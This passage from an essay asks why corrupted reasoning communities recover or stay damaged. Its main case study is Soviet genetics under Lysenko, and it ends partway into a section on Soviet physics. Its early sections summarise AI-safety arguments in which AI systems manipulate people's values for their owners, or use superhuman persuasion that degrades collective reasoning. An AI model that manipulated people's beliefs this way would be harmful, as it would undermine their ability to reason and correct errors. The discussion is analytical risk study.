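# What makes the corruption of a reasoning community recoverable or permanent

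## What corruption and recovery mean for a reasoning community

A reasoning community is a group whose members form beliefs by exchanging evidence and criticism. A scientific field is the clearest example, and a public that argues over its laws is another. Corruption is a change that makes such a community worse at finding and removing its own errors. Power, money, ideology and habit can all cause it. Soviet authorities, for example, backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics and silenced the geneticists who could have corrected it. Some communities have recovered from corruption within years, some took centuries, and some never regained what they lost. Why they differed has become a practical question because AI systems now take part in much human argument.

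The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces the idea that knowledge depends on criticism between people to John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper. Mill argued in 1859 that because human faculties are fallible, only open discussion can assure people that even their true beliefs are justified. Peirce thought a community of inquirers could attain the truth but no single inquirer could. Popper thought the function of criticism was to eliminate false theories, while Mill had hoped it would also improve them. On any of these views, a community's reliability comes from its members criticizing each other, and individual members can be quite unreasonable. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) takes up a related point from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, that confirmation bias, the habit of collecting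 evidence for one's own side, is useful in a group because other people attack the weak arguments. The bias becomes pathological only where nobody challenges it, so a field full of stubborn partisans may still be healthy.

### Error, protected error and lost capacity

A community that defends something false may be in any of three conditions, which look much the same from outside.

A reasoning community may simply be wrong. Doctors once believed that acid caused peptic ulcers, and they changed their minds after a new staining method revealed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*.

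Or something may be shielding the false belief from criticism. Censorship and the threat of losing a post can do this, and so can control over which evidence critics see. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, uses "epistemic corruption" for a knowledge system that loses integrity and stops providing the trusted knowledge people expect of it. In Sismondo's main example, drug companies and their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most of the clinical trials that the companies sponsor, and trials with negative results reach the journals less often than trials with positive ones. A 2017 review pooled 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. Their methods were no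 worse on the usual measures, and their blinding was better. Researchers were free to criticise the bias, and published hundreds of studies of it, but the evidence available to them had already been selected.

The remaining possibility is that the community has lost the ability to criticise at all. The people who knew the methods have left or died without training students, or the journals have gone, or the audience can no longer recognise a good objection. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a small-scale version in which a doctor stops reasoning about cases and adopts an AI system's opaque verdict without any understanding of why it might be right. The doctor then has little basis for doubting the verdict.

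Suppressed criticism differs from lost capacity in what would happen if the shielding ended overnight. Critics who had only kept quiet would soon speak up, but if the community had lost the capacity to criticize, little would change.

Only protected error and lost capacity count as corruption. Every community always holds some false beliefs, so a definition that included ordinary error would make every community corrupt and the word useless. The narrower definition also covers a community whose protected doctrine happens to be true. That community is still corrupt if its members would have gone on defending the doctrine had it been false. The definition compares what a community can do now with what it could do before, so it does not assume a pure starting point. As Sismondo remarks, purity "is always notional", and medical science never had it.

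If protected error lasts, it can also turn into lost capacity, because critics who are barred from teaching cannot train successors. This is one reason why how long an episode lasts matters.

### Judging a recovery

A reasoning community recovers when it regains the ability to correct itself. Dropping one false doctrine is not enough, because a field that does so on a new minister's orders has better beliefs but no better way of arriving at them.

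How long a recovery took depends on when one starts counting. Counting from the start of the corruption combines how long its cause lasted with how deep the damage went, while counting from the end of the cause measures only the damage. A field that revives two years after a hostile regime falls suffered shallow damage, even if it spent forty years under that regime.

A community can recover from inside only if it has kept some of its capacity, often in a refuge, a place inside or near it where dissenters could go on working and training successors. Rescue from outside requires an outside community, a group that kept the knowledge and standards alive because the corrupting pressure didn't reach it. If the pressure reached every community at once, such a rescue would be impossible, however mild the pressure was in any one place.

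Recovery can also be partial. Doctrine is usually the easiest part to restore, because a textbook from abroad is enough. Trained people take a generation to replace, and a burned archive may be gone for good. Standards, the shared sense of what counts as a serious objection, are hard even to observe. A field can agree with the world's textbooks again and still lack the people or habits that would catch its next mistake.

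Damage that persists after the pressure has gone is a lasting loss. Historians cannot observe whether it is permanent, because a community that has not recovered after eighty years might still recover. Applied to history, "permanent" can only mean that the damage has outlasted its cause by generations. Generations are a sensible unit because within one or two of them nearly everyone who lived under the pressure has retired or died. Fear and personal compromise can explain damage that lasts until then. Damage that lasts longer must be passed on through training, hiring or the shape of the institutions.

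Historical cases are also limited as evidence because their pressures all came from human beings. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social change among the past sources of instability. Past cases can show what communities do once a pressure lifts, but they are a poor guide to what happens under permanent pressure.

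Lock-in, as distinct from lasting loss, is a state in which a belief or arrangement has become dominant and new evidence no longer dislodges it, whether or not the original pressure continues. Other definitions differ. One by Stafforini and Vandermerwe, collected in *what is lock in*, requires only stability, so a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) confines the term to confident false beliefs that feedback loops have entrenched across a population. Resistance to new evidence is the part of the definition that matters for corruption, since a belief may also last because it is true and nothing has turned up against it.

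### How the question arose in work on AI

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed to two problems with human values that could remain even if AI systems did what their users wanted. Machine learning systems can behave erratically outside the range of inputs they were trained on, and an adversary can search for inputs, called adversarial examples, that make them fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People may judge sensibly only within a small, ill-defined range of situations, and badly outside it.

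The first of Dai's problems is corruption by accident. Well-meaning AI could give people new powers, or put them in strange situations, faster than their moral development could keep up. It could offer pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist. If asked for help with a moral question, it could sincerely give an extremely persuasive but wrong argument. By trying to find out what people most want, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values.

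Dai's other problem is deliberate corruption. Where many AI systems serve different owners, each owner gains by using theirs to shift other people's values in a convenient direction. Dai thought attack would be easier than defence. A manipulator can check whether the target's views have changed, and use the results to train a system to manipulate better. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. Refusing all outside contact would keep manipulators out but sacrifice one's own moral growth.

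Some safety researchers found the analogy weaker than it looks, because humans can reason explicitly as well as react, and explicit reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning check each other, but noted that motivated thinking often biases both in the same direction. That seems right, and it is also why the community matters, since other people's motives usually bias them in other directions.

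An entry added in October 2020 to *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, the list begun by Dai, described persuasion tools causing "a massive deterioration of collective epistemology". Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how this might happen. Ideologies already compete, and they succeed partly by spreading aggressively and keeping their followers. Two limits on them now are that ideas pass imperfectly from person to person and that being true still helps an idea somewhat. Highly persuasive AI would weaken both limits. People would then fear manipulation by other groups' systems and isolate themselves and their children, which would entrench the ideologies further. Barnes's pessimistic scenario ends with "lots of things like Lysenkoism".

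Barnes saw the larger danger in a world that has solved alignment in a narrow sense, where AI systems obey but people still lack the philosophical competence to stop persuasion from damaging their "reflection procedure". This is Barnes's term for the process by which people work out what to believe and want. Obedient systems would then serve goals that a damaged process had produced. Barnes was tentative about this, judged the threat perhaps ten times smaller than standard alignment failures, and observed that most past alarms about epistemic decline had been mistaken.

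Dai and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, argued over the permanence of corruption in the comments on Christiano's *decoupling deliberation from competition*. Christiano proposed letting AI systems compete on people's behalf so that people could deliberate in peace, though he conceded that competition also weeds out groups with bad habits of thought. Dai asked whether deliberation had got as far as it did only because of competition. The norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to keep up, and without such pressure epistemic norms might drift the way fashions in clothing do.

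Christiano saw little empirical support for widespread permanent backsliding. Dai agreed that direct evidence is hard to find, since nobody can see the far future, but pointed to severe backsliding in the present. Dai then asked what history or known mechanism made Christiano so confident that people eventually "snap out of" bad ideas. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would destroy more than 50 percent of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that failures the wisest living people could avoid would destroy 10 percent, mainly because people could lock in a poor view, and that harder ones would destroy another 10 percent. These guesses don't rest on data, but historical cases can partly answer Dai's question.

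### The objection that corruption is relative

The main objection to talking about corruption is that one outlook's corruption is another outlook's progress. When a devout society turns secular, believers see decay and secular observers see people correcting a mistake. Dai's analogy has the same difficulty. An image classifier that calls a cat a truck is wrong about the cat, but if human values go wrong outside their familiar range, it is unclear what they are wrong about. Dai's answer was that responses outside that range are close to random, and that it would be odd to treat random responses as anyone's real values. This answer doesn't cover someone who moves, coherently and contentedly, to values their earlier self would have detested.

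A better reply is to judge the community by its capacity to correct errors and leave open which of its beliefs are right. The philosopher of science Helen Longino proposed norms of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. There must be venues for criticism. Members must take criticism seriously enough that the spread of beliefs in the community changes over time in response. The standards of argument must be public. Intellectual authority must be equal in that every perspective starts with a claim to a hearing, though a perspective can lose equal standing by refusing to engage with criticism. These norms do not require any particular doctrine, so an observer who knows nothing of a field's subject can still find out whether its journals print objections and whether its critics keep their jobs.

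The reply has two weak points. Procedures can look sound while the results are biased, as happened in the drug trials, which looked sound on every standard measure of method. The norms are also not neutral. *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge* (2024) argues that Longino's account ultimately relies on a form of political liberalism, so someone who rejects liberalism can reject the norms too. The disagreement is still narrower than it was, because a community that admits it might be wrong has reason to want its errors found, whatever its politics. A community that claims certainty can consistently refuse criticism, but it can then hardly present its beliefs as the outcome of open argument.

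In science, the reply is backed by an independent test, a check whose result the defenders of a claim cannot control, such as a harvest or a working device. Moral questions have no such test, but Elizabeth Anderson (2023) applies the same strategy to them in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*. Anderson evaluates the process that produced a change in moral norms, so that the change can be called progress without begging the question. If the change came about through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the outcome is better. Reducing bias is one such process. Another is what pragmatists call an experiment in living, in which people try out a norm and see how life under it goes.

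Anderson's cases come from the abolition of slavery. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that John Newton, a deeply religious slave trader, had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it seriously. Principle alone had settled little, because defenders of slavery could accept the Golden Rule but dispute how it applied. After abolition, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with free labour. Anderson argues in the 2014 lecture *The Quest for Free Labor* that freed people, by contesting the terms of their labour, were critical in shaping others' understanding of freedom. More generally, Anderson claims that such experiments are more likely to correct systematic moral bias when everyone affected can help construct and interpret them.

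This is the closest thing morals have to a test, but it is a much weaker test than a harvest. People must interpret the result, and who gets to interpret it is itself a moral question, which slaveholders answered by excluding the enslaved. Nearly everyone now endorses abolition, which also makes it easy to credit the process that led to it. So for moral questions, the reply helps us identify a community that has stopped listening to the people its norms affect, but it doesn't establish where an open community will end up. A commenter on Barnes's essay saw the same gap in the training of AI systems, noting that developers can ask human raters whether a philosophical argument persuaded them as easily as they can ask about anything else, but that there is little idea of what would make the argument correct.

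## Soviet genetics under Lysenko, 1930s to 1965

In the 1920s the Soviet Union had one of the world's strongest communities of geneticists. Its best-known member, the botanist Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries because he believed breeders could end hunger if they had the whole world's crop varieties. He also built a national network of breeding stations. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes constant exchange with the West. The American geneticists Hermann Muller and Calvin Bridges worked in the Soviet Union, and several Soviet geneticists worked in the United States. More than 2,000 people came to a national congress of geneticists and breeders in January 1929, and the country's leaders sent telegrams of welcome. A year later Vavilov wrote to a colleague in America that research conditions kept improving.

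The Soviet government supported genetics because it expected it to help with the food supply. At the end of the 1920s Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms, which threw agriculture into crisis. Officials began to demand quick results from scientists. Geneticists promised new crop varieties in four to five years, while Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, promised them in two or three.

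### What Lysenko claimed

Winter wheat needs a period of cold before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn. If they sow it in spring, it produces leaves but little or no grain. A farmer can supply the missing cold by moistening and chilling the seed before sowing it in spring, a treatment Lysenko called vernalization. The effect is real, and researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied it before him, though none had found that it increased yields.

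Lysenko said that vernalization would greatly increase yields. He also said that a vernalized plant would pass the change on to its offspring, which geneticists already knew to be false. They had shown that organisms inherit genes, which are separate units carried on chromosomes in the cell nucleus. Genes pass from parent to offspring unchanged except for occasional mutations, and mutations do not arise because the organism needs them. Cold can bring a wheat plant into flower, but it does not change the genes in the grain, so the next generation of a winter variety needs chilling again.

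Lysenko rejected genes altogether. With Isai Prezent, a Marxist ideologist who joined him in 1932, he taught that breeders could "retrain" a plant's heredity by changing its surroundings. He later claimed to have turned durum wheat, which has 28 chromosomes, into bread wheat, which has 42, by sowing it in autumn for a few years. He also denied that plants of the same species compete with one another. He named these doctrines after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who had recently died and whose main ideas had nothing in common with them. His refusal to use statistics did at least as much harm as any of these doctrines, because without statistics nobody can distinguish the effect of a treatment from the effect of good soil or a wet spring.

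In November 1929 four leading breeders and plant scientists called vernalization promising and advised thorough trials before farms adopted it widely. Officials ignored them and ordered its immediate use in 1931. By 1937, according to Lysenko's own figures, farms were sowing 8.9 million hectares with vernalized seed. The evidence of success came mostly from questionnaires that farms filled in, and Lysenko published the results in a journal he edited. Huxley's *Revelations in Science*, an essay in an online magazine, reports that the breeder Petr Konstantinov calculated a gain of about 4 kilograms per hectare in 1935. That would be around half a percent of an ordinary Soviet wheat harvest of the period. The treatment was also laborious and reduced the share of seeds that germinated.

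A harvest can test a farming method independently of doctrine, but only if someone compares treated fields with untreated ones and reports the difference honestly. Farm managers had orders to use Lysenko's method and good reason to report that it worked. When failures became too obvious to hide, Lysenko blamed enemies and promised something new, and that failure would take another few years to show.

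### From rivalry to prohibition

Vavilov helped Lysenko rise. After the famine of 1932–1933, in which about 6 million people died, the commissar for agriculture asked Vavilov to give Lysenko full assistance, and Borinskaya and colleagues judge that he did so in good faith. Vavilov hoped that vernalization would make plants from different climates flower at the same time, so that breeders could cross them.

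In a 1935 speech, Lysenko compared his scientific critics to peasants who resisted collectivization, and Stalin, who was in the audience, stood and called out "Bravo". Vavilov lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences the same year. During the Great Purge of 1936–1938 the secret police shot Vavilov's successor and two deputies, and Lysenko became president in 1938. In June 1939 Lysenko and Prezent wrote to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, complaining that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements and trying to create the impression that the Soviet Union persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in August 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in early 1943. His former student Iohann Eichfeld, who had become a supporter of Lysenko, took charge of Vavilov's Institute of Plant Industry and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers.

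Yet genetics survived these years as a working field. Schools and universities went on teaching it, and biologists went on criticizing Lysenko in public, more boldly after the war. In December 1945 leaders of the Academy of Sciences, the country's main scientific body and separate from Lysenko's agricultural academy, protested against Lysenko's election to its governing presidium. *Lysenkoism in Biology* recounts that the main Soviet philosophical journal published an article against him in 1947. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the science section of the party's Central Committee, attacked Lysenko in a talk to party officials for trying to suppress other approaches.

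Borinskaya and colleagues think the geneticists had no chance of winning, though many people have concluded that they came close. Another famine had just killed about 2 million people, and Stalin wanted a remedy and someone to blame. The Cold War had made any sympathy with Western science suspect. Stalin had also given Lysenko 200 grams of seed of a branching wheat, and Lysenko promised it would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800, or 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions. In October 1947, six months before Zhdanov's speech, Stalin wrote to Lysenko that Michurin's theory was the only scientific one in biology and that the party would support it. Zhdanov eventually wrote Stalin a letter of repentance.

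The ban on genetics came at a session of the agricultural academy in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Two weeks earlier the government had appointed 35 new full members without an election. The official verbatim record, *The Situation in Biological Science* (1948), states that 47 full members took part, so up to three quarters of them may have been new appointees. Stalin had edited Lysenko's opening speech. Of the 56 other speakers, only eight defended genetics. One of them, Joseph Rapoport, predicted that biologists would soon understand what genes are made of. In his closing statement Lysenko announced that the Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it". Everyone present understood that further criticism would be disobedience to the party. Three of the eight recanted at once and most of the others later, but Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

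### How the doctrine held

The party imposed Lysenko's doctrine mainly by controlling who held academic posts. Within days its Central Committee began replacing the heads of the main biology and agronomy institutions. Prezent took over the biology faculty at Moscow State University and the department of Darwinism at Leningrad. Lysenko took over genetics and breeding at the country's leading agricultural college, in addition to the Institute of Genetics, which he had headed since Vavilov's arrest. On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. These appointments determined what biology students would learn and who would examine them. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories destroyed their mutant strains, the specially bred stocks that geneticists need for experiments.

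The state also issued 200,000 copies of the session's proceedings by the end of August. They included the eight defences of genetics, but readers saw these alongside the announcement that the party had decided the matter.

Public recantation kept critics from knowing how many they were. The geneticist Anton Zhebrak wrote in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, that as a party member he could not hold views the Central Committee had found mistaken. He did not say that the evidence had changed his mind. Economists call this preference falsification, saying in public what one does not believe in private because dissent is risky. Sergei Vavilov, a physicist, Nikolai's brother and president of the Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas and promised to eliminate "reactionary" biology. In his diary he wrote, "Everything is so sad and shameful." Because he had submitted, the party let him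 purge the Academy himself, and the Academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

Some breeders pretended to conform and carried on as before. Pavel Luk'ianenko, another of Vavilov's students, had bred a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods, but told the 1948 session that he had followed Michurin. This kept good methods in use, but it gave Lysenko credit for other people's successes and made harvests an even less reliable test of his theories.

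Fear kept the rest of the system in place. Yurii Polianskii, a biologist and war veteran who lost his post at Leningrad University, recalled in 1987 that people feared breaking under interrogation and incriminating their friends more than they feared for themselves. The geneticist Sergei Chetverikov resigned and refused to recant because, he said, no other geneticist would have believed him.

### How many people lost their posts or lives

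The most reliable figures come from lists of named people. The secret police shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938. At the Institute of Plant Industry, at least 10 leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 more survived long terms of prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs after Vavilov's arrest. Borinskaya and colleagues, who give these numbers, warn that the institute's list is far from complete, so its counts are minimums. No total exists for the geneticists and agronomists who died in the Great Purge.

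The geneticist Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an Academy commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 university teachers dismissed in the autumn of 1948 alone, 66 of them professors. For everyone dismissed, demoted or removed from a leading position, he gave only an estimate of "several thousands", which combines very different harms. Popular accounts usually give 3,000 biologists dismissed or imprisoned, while another estimate is 300 geneticists. Both could be right, since genetics was a small field and the purge also reached botanists, physiologists and others.

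It is hard to say how many people died because of the dispute over genetics. Most of the killing took place between 1936 and 1943, when the police were also shooting people who had no connection to the dispute. The link is clear enough in Vavilov's case, because the denunciation survives. In other cases a scientific enemy may have supplied the accusation, or the police may have acted without one. For the period after the 1948 session, Borinskaya and colleagues record three deaths, all suicides: the mycologist Konstantin Murashinskii, the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin, and Aleksandr Promptov, a founder of Soviet research on animal behaviour.

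### The recovery, step by step

Lysenko's position began to weaken while Stalin was still alive. In 1951 Prezent lost his posts and his party membership. In 1952, with Stalin's permission, the country's main botanical journal published an attack on Lysenko's theory of species. Its author, Nikolai Turbin, had himself taken over a dismissed geneticist's department in 1948. Stalin's death in March 1953 was the first real cause of the recovery, because it made speaking out less dangerous. Other biology journals soon began publishing arguments about species. This was more a symptom of the change than a cause, since editors had waited for the Central Committee to approve the discussion. At Leningrad University, two defenders of genetics led the biology faculty from 1953 to 1955 and brought back people expelled in 1948. Lectures on genetics resumed there in 1955.

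In October 1955 about 300 scientists sent the party leadership a long memorandum demanding an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. Three biologists wrote the memorandum, known as the Letter of Three Hundred, and collected the signatures. Supporters included the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm and leading figures in the nuclear and space programmes. Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, reportedly called it outrageous, but Lysenko gave up the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956. In April of that year, a further *Letter to the presidium of the Communist party central Committee* (1956) defended the use of physical and mathematical methods in biology, which Lysenko and his followers held in contempt.

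The 1955 letter was mainly a symptom of the political thaw, and its authors could hardly have collected the signatures in 1950. But it also cost Lysenko an important post and showed each signer that hundreds of others agreed. The public could not read it until *Pravda* printed the text in January 1989. One of its three authors, the cytologist Vladimir Aleksandrov, did not publish his memoir of the period, *Difficult Years of Soviet Biology*, until 1993, after the Soviet Union had ended.

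Physicists gave geneticists places to work. The state needed physicists for its weapons, so they could oppose Lysenko with less risk. Ichikawa's *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony* reconstructs what they did from the Academy's minutes. In October 1956 five of them, including Tamm and Pyotr Kapitsa, proposed postponing the election of the Academy's president because the Academy had still not set up a genetics institute under Nikolai Dubinin, one of Lysenko's main opponents. They lost, but their argument gained support. Hydrogen bomb tests had made the effects of radiation on living things a military question, and nobody could study inherited damage without genetics. Kapitsa told the presidium in March 1957 that "the future war would be decided by biologists". Rapoport, who had been out of science since refusing to recant, received a department at the Institute of Chemical Physics.

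In June 1957 the Academy founded the Institute of Cytology and Genetics near Novosibirsk, in Siberia, and let Dubinin choose its staff and subjects freely. By the end of 1958 it had 23 laboratories. Radiation had been the justification for the institute, but only two of the laboratories had radiation in their names. The rest worked on almost everything else in genetics, from plant breeding to cancer and viruses.

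Historians disagree about why this was possible. Slava Gerovitch emphasizes a movement among scientists. In his account, the mathematician Aleksei Liapunov, whose two daughters wanted to become biologists, invited geneticists to a private study circle and came to see restoring biology as the most urgent problem in Soviet science. Ichikawa gives more weight to the nuclear arms race and the autonomy of the Academy's Siberian branch. The two accounts are compatible, because the arms race gave scientists an argument that officials would accept, and the circle helps explain why physicists and mathematicians wanted to make it. In either account, the shelter contributed more to the speed of the recovery than to Lysenko's fall, because when he fell the country already had a functioning genetics institute whose staff had spent seven years training people.

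Meanwhile Lysenko had recovered his influence. Khrushchev faced a farm crisis and liked cheap methods of raising yields, and from 1957 he backed Lysenko openly. In January 1959 a party commission full of Lysenko's allies travelled to Novosibirsk. Its members complained that Dubinin was developing only one of the two directions in biology, and they asked for room for theirs without openly asking for a monopoly. The branch's chairman, the mathematician Mikhail Lavrent'ev, politely agreed but regretted that he was short of space. On Longino's norms, the commission's members had lost their claim to an equal hearing because they had spent a decade shutting the other direction out, though their appeal to pluralism had some force in the abstract. Khrushchev publicly condemned Dubinin that summer, and Dubinin lost the directorship soon afterwards, but the institute survived under another geneticist,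 Dmitri Belyaev.

Lysenko returned to the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1961–1962 (Saura, 2011, *Valetieteilijä Lysenko ja suomalaiset*). In January 1963 the party and government issued a decree on the development of biology, and a meeting at the Academy of Sciences then adopted 135 research topics, most of them based on Lysenko's agronomy. Mstislav Keldysh, who had supported the 1955 letter and was now president of the Academy, closed the meeting by briefly endorsing diverse methods. Kapitsa and Dubinin sat through four hours of it in silence. Khrushchev's patronage delayed Lysenko's fall by about eight years. That patronage also shows how far the geneticists still were from being able to win by argument.

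In June 1964 Lysenko's deputy Nikolai Nuzhdin, who had once declared the chromosome theory contrary to materialism, stood for full membership of the Academy of Sciences. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told the assembly that Lysenko was responsible for the backwardness of Soviet biology and for the dismissal, arrest and even death of many real scientists. The members rejected Nuzhdin by a large majority. They had kept quiet in 1963, but Academy elections used a secret ballot, which let them express their opinions at little risk. The vote reflected a change of opinion that had happened years earlier. It did not remove Lysenko from any post, and it infuriated Khrushchev.

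The deciding event was Khrushchev's fall in October 1964. His colleagues removed him for reasons that went far beyond biology, and Lysenko lost his protector. Within weeks, newspapers began to print criticism of Lysenko. In 1965 he lost control of the Institute of Genetics and kept only his experimental farm at Lenin Hills, outside Moscow.

A commission then examined the farm's records, including its dairy records. Lysenko had crossed cows of larger breeds with bulls of the Jersey breed, which is small but gives very rich milk. He claimed that feeding the pregnant cows generously would produce large calves, and that their descendants would keep giving rich milk however little Jersey ancestry they had. According to genetics, the richness should fall as the Jersey share halves in each generation. The commission found that the farm was better supplied than its neighbours, that its staff had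 removed cows with thin milk from the herd, and that milk yield per cow had fallen. Lysenko had also made no proper comparison with other cattle. The Academy published the findings in late 1965.

The audit was a result of political change, because nobody could have carried it out while Khrushchev was in power. But it also made it harder for Lysenko's defenders to blame his fall merely on a change of leaders. Scientists had been saying for thirty years that his results were unreliable, and now outsiders had checked his own records.

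### Ideology or patronage

Marxist ideology is the most familiar explanation for Lysenkoism. Lysenko claimed that changed conditions could remake living things, which suited a state that hoped to remake people. Stalin himself believed that organisms inherit acquired traits. Prezent supplied the political language, calling genes "idealist" and geneticists servants of capitalism.

David Joravsky challenged this explanation in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), tracing the trouble to farm policy. He argued that political bosses who had wrecked agriculture wanted to believe in cheap remedies and deceived themselves about the results. Loren Graham also denied that Marxist philosophy led to Lysenko's biology, and stressed Lysenko's usefulness in getting resentful peasants back to work. Nikolai Krementsov's *Stalinist Science* (1997) focuses on patronage. Scientists on both sides sought protectors in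 the party and argued in its language, and the start of the Cold War decided which protectors prevailed in 1948. Nils Roll-Hansen's *The Lysenko Effect* (2005) puts part of the responsibility on scientists and on a science policy that most of them accepted. Lysenko's early work looked respectable, and the demand for practical usefulness made it hard to oppose a man who promised more food. Valery Soyfer, a Soviet biologist who later emigrated, blames the Communist regime and Lysenko's own ruthlessness more directly.

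The timing suggests that patronage and farm policy explain Lysenko's power better than Marxist ideology does. Marxism was already the official ideology in the 1920s, when the state supported genetics generously and some leading geneticists were committed Marxists. It was still the official ideology in 1965, when the state dropped Lysenko within months of removing Khrushchev, who had favoured him. Stalin's editing of Lysenko's 1948 speech also supports this explanation. He struck out a section on the falsity of "bourgeois" biology and apparently did not accept that every science belongs to a class. Lysenko also gained influence after each famine or farm crisis, under leaders as different as Stalin and Khrushchev.

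Ideology still explains why the critics found it so hard to respond, which the other accounts do not. A patron can give a favourite a post without making disagreement a crime. Framing a dispute about wheat in ideological terms made it a question of loyalty, and let Lysenko ask the state to ban his rivals' subject as well as fund his own. Ideology probably does more to explain why the suppression was so complete than why Lysenko was chosen.

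### What did not come back

Some parts of Soviet genetics recovered quickly. Mikhail Lobashev's textbook, the first on genetics since the 1948 session, appeared in 1963, and genetics returned to the curriculum after 1964. Vavilov's seed collection had also survived, partly because staff starved during the siege of Leningrad rather than eat it.

People were harder to replace, because for sixteen years most biology students had learned Lysenko's doctrine. During those years, researchers abroad worked out the structure of DNA and founded molecular biology. Borinskaya and colleagues think the consequences persist because several generations of biologists grew up under Lysenko's dominance.

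Lysenko caused only part of the delay in Soviet molecular biology. In the meetings that Ichikawa describes, scientists complained as much about equipment as about doctrine. Soviet instruments for working with radioactive isotopes were poor, inspectors had closed many laboratories for lack of protective gear, and biologists were short of electron microscopes. The institute for radiation and physical-chemical biology that the Academy founded in April 1957 still lacked proper working space a year later. Without Lysenko, the Soviet Union would probably still have come late to the field, though with far more people able to catch up.

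European wheat yields were one and a half times as high as Soviet yields in the 1950s and three times as high by the 1970s. In his essay, Huxley blames Lysenko for this gap, but most of the widening came shortly before his fall or after it, which suggests that the organization of Soviet farming did more of the damage.

Lysenko's followers mostly kept their positions. They continued to run the agricultural academy and departments in agricultural colleges and several universities, and they continued to train students. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August 1948 session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. Even Lysenko kept an office at the Academy of Sciences, where Graham left him draft articles in 1971, hoping to provoke a reply (Graham 2018).

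The ability to examine what had happened took longest to return. An unspoken ban on criticizing Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, and people who investigated the August session were prosecuted or driven out of the country. Soviet biologists could use correct genetics from 1965, but for another twenty years they could not openly discuss how their field had lost it. If recovery means regaining the ability to correct errors, it was incomplete until then.

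The end of the ban also allowed Lysenko's admirers to defend him. In 2014 one of his former students, Pyotr Kononkov, published a book that presents him as a patriot who saved the country from famine and geneticists as national traitors. A Russian culture ministry programme supported the book. *Unknown Lysenko* (Zhivotovsky, 2014) offered a more scholarly defence. Zhivotovsky, a biostatistician at the Academy's genetics institute, described both Lysenko's achievements and his mistakes, and argued that he was a founder of plant developmental biology in Russia.

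Zhivotovsky also presents Lysenko as a pioneer of epigenetics, the study of changes in how cells use genes that leave the genes themselves unaltered. Vernalization does work this way. Cold changes the activity of certain genes, and the plant's cells keep that change as they divide. But the plant resets it when it forms seeds, so each generation needs its own exposure to cold. Modern research therefore supports the effect of cold on the plant, which was known before Lysenko, but contradicts his claim that the plant's offspring inherit it.

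Russian geneticists and historians answered these books at length and in public, which they could not have done in 1948 or even in 1975. Borinskaya and colleagues observe that the writers who defend Lysenko all studied from Lysenkoist textbooks and began their careers in institutes controlled by his students and followers. Training can't be the whole explanation, since most biologists with the same education did not become his defenders. The revival also drew on nostalgia for Stalin and anti-Western feeling, and it coincided with officials' attempts to take the main building and experimental land of Vavilov's old institute.

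## Soviet physics and cybernetics, and Lysenko's doctrine in other countries

Ideology, patronage and farm policy all affected Soviet genetics at the same time, so its history alone cannot show which mattered most. Two comparisons help separate their effects. Soviet physicists and computer specialists lived under the same party in the same years and fared much better than the geneticists. Lysenko's doctrine also spread to Poland, East Germany and China after 1948, and the damage differed by country.

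### The physics conference of 1949

Soviet philosophers could attack modern physics with a charge that Lenin had already made. In *Materialism and Empiriocriticism*, which he wrote in 1908–1909, he accused some physicists of "physical idealism", meaning that they doubted whether the world exists outside the mind. Quantum mechanics seemed open to this charge because it does not give a particle an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time, and because, according to Niels Bohr's principle of complementarity, what physicists can say about the particle depends on which experiment they do. As Pechenkin (2025) recounts in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union*, the Moscow philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov called Bohr's philosophy garbage in a newspaper for intellectuals in April 1948. Maksimov objected even more strongly to Einstein's theory of relativity.

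Physicists took up this charge because of a rivalry between Moscow University and the Academy of Sciences, according to Alexei Kojevnikov's *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996), which reconstructs the affair from party and academy archives. University professors complained that the Academy's members monopolized journals, money and privileges, and the academicians replied that the professors did poor science. In 1944 the university's physics department passed over Igor Tamm for the chair of theoretical physics that he had held before the war. The academicians protested, and two years later they briefly got their own people appointed. After Lysenko's victory in August 1948, the university physicists saw a chance to attack.

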